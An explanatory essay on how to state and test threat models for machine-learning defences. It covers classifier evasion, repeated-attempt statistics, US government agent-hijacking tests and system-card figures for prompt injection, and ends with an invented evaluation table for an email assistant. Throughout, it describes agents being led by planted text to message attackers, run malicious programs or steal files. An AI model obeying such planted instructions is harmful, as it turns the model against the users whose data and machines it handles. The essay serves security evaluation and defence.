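Whether an exact-text output filter is good enough depends on whether its developer is worried about accidental leaks or deliberate theft. The developer can't choose between these threat models by testing the filter, because that choice determines which tests count. The choice has to be based on who would attack the system, what they would gain, and what they could change or find out.

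### Do real attackers resemble the standard one?

The standard attacker in research on image classifiers has the model's parameters but may make only tiny changes to a picture. Critics say few real attackers are like this. Some think the standard attacker has too little freedom, and others think it knows too much.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers often have more freedom than a limit to imperceptible changes allows. They looked for a real product whose attackers would face that limit and couldn't find a convincing one. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing can get past software that recognises the broadcast by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. A spammer can make an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.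 Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over without any knowledge of machine learning.

An attacker may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe one who submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Defences often make this easier by raising the error rate on unaltered pictures. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, training against ℓ∞ changes raised that rate from 4.3% to 8.0%, which would cut the average number of tries this attacker needs from 23 to 12 or 13.

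Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, took a different view of ordinary errors. He argued that security also depends on how easily attackers can find and repeat an error, and that developers should weigh the two kinds of accuracy by the conditions they expect. The break-even point is easy to work out. Suppose a share q of the inputs comes from attackers, and a defence loses c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs but gains g points on attacked ones. It reduces the total number of mistakes when

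q > c / (c + g).

Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network loses 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures (c). It gains 71.0 points against ℓ∞ attackers (g), so the defence reduces total errors once they send more than about 5% of the pictures. Against ℓ1 attackers, it gains only 16.4 points, and the threshold is 18%. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the thresholds fall to about 0.5% and 2.2%.

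Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, question how much knowledge threat models assume attackers have. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its deep-learning detector had been uncertain about. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

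Many attackers also can't study the model they are attacking. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning. A spammer has to get past all four without an immediate verdict to learn from. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to programs that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see these programs' gradients or send them queries, so the paper considers most defences against gradient attacks on them a poor use of money.

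This is good evidence that simple tricks work and that attackers use them, but weaker evidence that attackers never use more sophisticated methods. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page optimised well enough for the detector to confidently label it harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves write "we cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. Sophisticated attacks also take less skill than they did in 2023, now that coding agents can write attacks on particular defences.

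### The case for assuming an informed attacker

Gradients are a quick way to find inputs on which the model fails, so an evaluator can use them without predicting that criminals will. An attacker might find similar inputs by another route. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives this answer to the objection that real attackers lack the knowledge a gradient attack requires. It uses a gradient attack and assumes that a real attacker could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best.

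Evaluating a system against an informed attacker is also useful when no attack is expected. Carlini and colleagues point out that some researchers want to know how badly a system could fail in unpredictable surroundings, or how far it falls short of human perception. Both questions are about the worst case, so the evaluator should use every available tool to search for it.

Developers can't rely on secrecy either. The Chinese news article *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that a text presented as Claude Fable 5.1's full hidden instructions appeared online within hours of the model's release. Attackers who start with no inside information can also learn from each reply, as language models did when they attacked one another over 15 rounds.

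On the complaint about freedom, Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes don't match real threats. They defend these limits by arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. This follows if the realistic attacker can make the tiny changes as well as larger ones, because a larger perturbation set never lowers the risk. The argument therefore holds for an attacker who uploads image files, but not for one who can only put a sticker on a road sign and has no control over individual pixels.

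The evidence for the informed attacker shows what such a person could do, but it doesn't establish how many there are. Incident data cover the attacks that are common now, so they don't show what attackers could do if those attacks stopped working. An evaluation therefore needs both simple and sophisticated attacks. A developer who tests only the sophisticated ones may overlook an attack as simple as knocking over the stop sign.

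### Defences that stop only unskilled attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about which defences to install and the second is about what counts as evidence of robustness.

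Suppose 1,000 people attack a service, 950 of them with a tool they downloaded and 50 with attacks of their own. A filter that stops only the downloaded tool stops 95% of the attackers. That protection is well worth having, but it may not last, because if one of the 50 publishes a method that works, the other 950 can download it.

How much robustness to later attacks matters depends on whether the defender can respond to them. A spam filter's operator can update it the same day, so a defence against this week's spam is useful even if it fails next month. A developer who has released a model's parameters can't change the copies that other people already have, so they need a defence that will also hold against later attacks.

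### Attacks outside the stated threat

A classifier can meet its robustness claim and still be too easy to fool for its intended use. As of July 2018, nobody had broken an MNIST classifier by Madry and colleagues within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. But when Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and changed only background pixels, its accuracy fell to 0%, even though the digits remained easy to read. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

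Neither attack refutes the claim about changes of up to 0.3, because both exceed that limit. But suppose a social network used the same kind of defence in a filter that stops people from posting intimate pictures of a former partner. The person posting cares only that the victim stays recognisable and can draw as many lines on the background as they like, so the ℓ∞ claim, though true, is of almost no use in judging the filter.

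Some attacks outside the threat model don't have this effect. We learn little about the upload filter from an attack that requires changing the model's parameters on the social network's own servers, since anyone with that access could switch the filter off. So someone who reports an attack outside the threat model should also explain why the people the defence is meant to stop could carry it out and would want to. The developer should set the threat model before testing instead of narrowing it after each successful attack.

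### How attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, an attacker who makes k = 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Two developers could therefore report 1% and 63% for the same system, because one measured success per attempt and the other measured success over 100 attempts.

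The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This often isn't true, because some test cases are easier to attack than others. Take 100 test cases with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If the rate is 1% in every case, 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. If every attempt succeeds on one case and none succeeds on the other 99, the average is still 1%, but any number of attempts will break only one case.

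An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts from the first attempt. Resending the same text to a system that always gives the same answer does not raise the chance of success.

Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with complete knowledge of the software and the model. They therefore suggest that a system should stop responding after several suspicious inputs. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, allowing five attempts instead of 100 lowers the attacker's overall chance from 63% to about 5%. But an attacker who can open 20 accounts still gets 100 attempts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

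The number of attempts is also an incomplete measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest where teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. A defender who wants time to react should worry more about the faster team.

### The US government's agent-hijacking tests

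In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the effects of tailored attacks and repeated attempts on an AI agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that is now several generations old. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks.

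The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Attackers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in the office environment. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to know much about the agent's environment.

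For the second test, the institute used five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt in every case had had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have broken practically all the cases. The 80% rate suggests that in some cases the attack almost never worked. The test repeated the same attacks instead of improving them, so a different attack might still have worked in those cases.

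The 57% average also combined attacks that differ greatly in harm. Attacks that got the agent to download and run a malicious program often succeeded, and they could give the attacker control of the user's computer. Large-scale file theft succeeded much less often, but a single success would be serious. A developer might reasonably accept a 5% success rate for the harmless email but not for the theft.

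About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. That result alone is little help in comparing the models, because with around 19,000 attempts per model, even one that fails once in 10,000 attempts has an 85% chance of failing at least once. The success rates were more informative and differed sharply between models. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

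### What system cards state

Developers publish many of these results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate success rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, these were the success rates:

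| Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | – |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate on one attempt would rise to 86% after ten. The measured rate was still below 86% after 200 attempts, so here too some cases must have been much harder than others.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has separate sections for coding, computer use and web browsing. The two models have identical parameters but different safeguards, and the card identifies which of them each test used. Its summary calls Mythos 5.1 Anthropic's most robust model so far, but limits this main claim to one named benchmark for planted instructions.

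Besides the setting, the attempts and the safeguards, readers need to know how strong the attacker was, including which models it practised on and for how long. The two Shade results for Claude Opus 5 in the same card are far apart even though the setting, attempts and safeguards match.

The figures TechRepublic reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usefully separate attacks typed into the chat from attacks hidden in content, but neither figure measures how well the model would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

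Results should also come from the product that people will use. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in 2025, the software developer Simon Willison complained that the announcement gave few details about prompt injection. It mostly referred readers to an earlier system card for a different product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's head of security later discussed the browser's risks.

### What the official guidance asks for

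In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a common vocabulary for such claims, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. They classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They say that results in this field are routinely impossible to compare because researchers make different assumptions and use different methods.

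The guidance recommends testing beyond a list of known attacks. A defence should also work against attacks its developers did not foresee, so the developers should try to break it themselves. They should measure robustness together with accuracy and other qualities, because improving one may worsen another. The guidance is voluntary and deliberately sets no acceptable level of risk, since that depends on the use.

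Standard labels can hide differences in what the attacker knows, so it is safer to list what the attacker has. Apruzzese and colleagues collected definitions from published papers and found one "white-box" attacker with the training data and another without it. They also found one "black-box" attacker with no access to similar data and another that already owns models trained for the same task.

Publishing the code and the trained model also helps, because outsiders can then test the claim directly. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye's team, in its study of the 2018 defences, spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

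### A report for an email assistant

Here is how a developer might report results for an invented assistant that reads a user's inbox, writes summaries and sends messages. The report starts with the facts that apply to every test:

- The tests used version 3.2 of the assistant with its injection filter switched on. Changing the model or the filter makes the results out of date.
- The test cases are a random sample of tasks from office inboxes. Nobody used them to develop the defence.
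- For attacks on the assistant's actions, a program checks the mail server's log for the forbidden action. Two people judge the summaries and the phishing emails.
- The single attempts came from a public collection of attacks. For the 100-attempt test, an automated search and four experienced testers worked for two weeks, and the developer counted a case as broken if either succeeded.
- The assistant completes 78% of ordinary tasks with the filter and 82% without it.

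Each cell in the table then contains a claim about the share of cases in which the attacker succeeds at least once, followed by the test result in brackets.

| Attack | One attempt, defence unknown | 100 attempts with feedback, design known | 100 attempts, parameters also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in an email makes the assistant send a message to the attacker | At most 1% (0 of 400) | At most 25% (36 of 200) | Untested |
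| Text in an attached image does the same | At most 5% (4 of 200) | Untested | Untested |
| A false statement in an email appears as fact in a summary | At most 60% (104 of 200) | Untested | Untested |
| A user gets the assistant to write a phishing email | At most 10% (12 of 200) | Untested | Untested |
| Text in an email makes the assistant delete a message | Never (it has no delete function) | Never | Never |

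The claims are a little higher than the measured rates to allow for luck in the choice of cases. For example, 0 successes in 400 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. This margin doesn't allow for a better attack, so any of the claims could turn out to be false. The 25% claim is wrong if an outsider who knows the design breaks 80 of 200 new cases within 100 attempts each. It still holds if the outsider needs 5,000 attempts per case, though customers would want to know about that result.

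The result in the last row comes from the assistant's design rather than a test. Anyone with the code can check it by reading the list of functions the assistant may call. It holds for all three attackers unless the surrounding software has a flaw.

"Untested" leaves open whether the assistant is safe or broken, but readers can infer something from the neighbouring cells. An attacker with more knowledge and more attempts can do at least as well as one with less. Since false statements got into about half of the summaries at the first attempt, a reader should expect the assistant to do no better in the two untested cells in that row.

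The developer could instead add up all the tested cases, find 156 successful attacks in 1,200, and advertise the assistant as "87% secure". That number depends on the mix of tests as much as on the assistant. Adding 2,000 more single-attempt cases like those in the first cell, with no successful attacks, would raise it to 95%. Leaving out the summaries would do the same. A law firm that receives most of its post as scanned images couldn't tell from either score that nobody had tried a persistent attack through an image.
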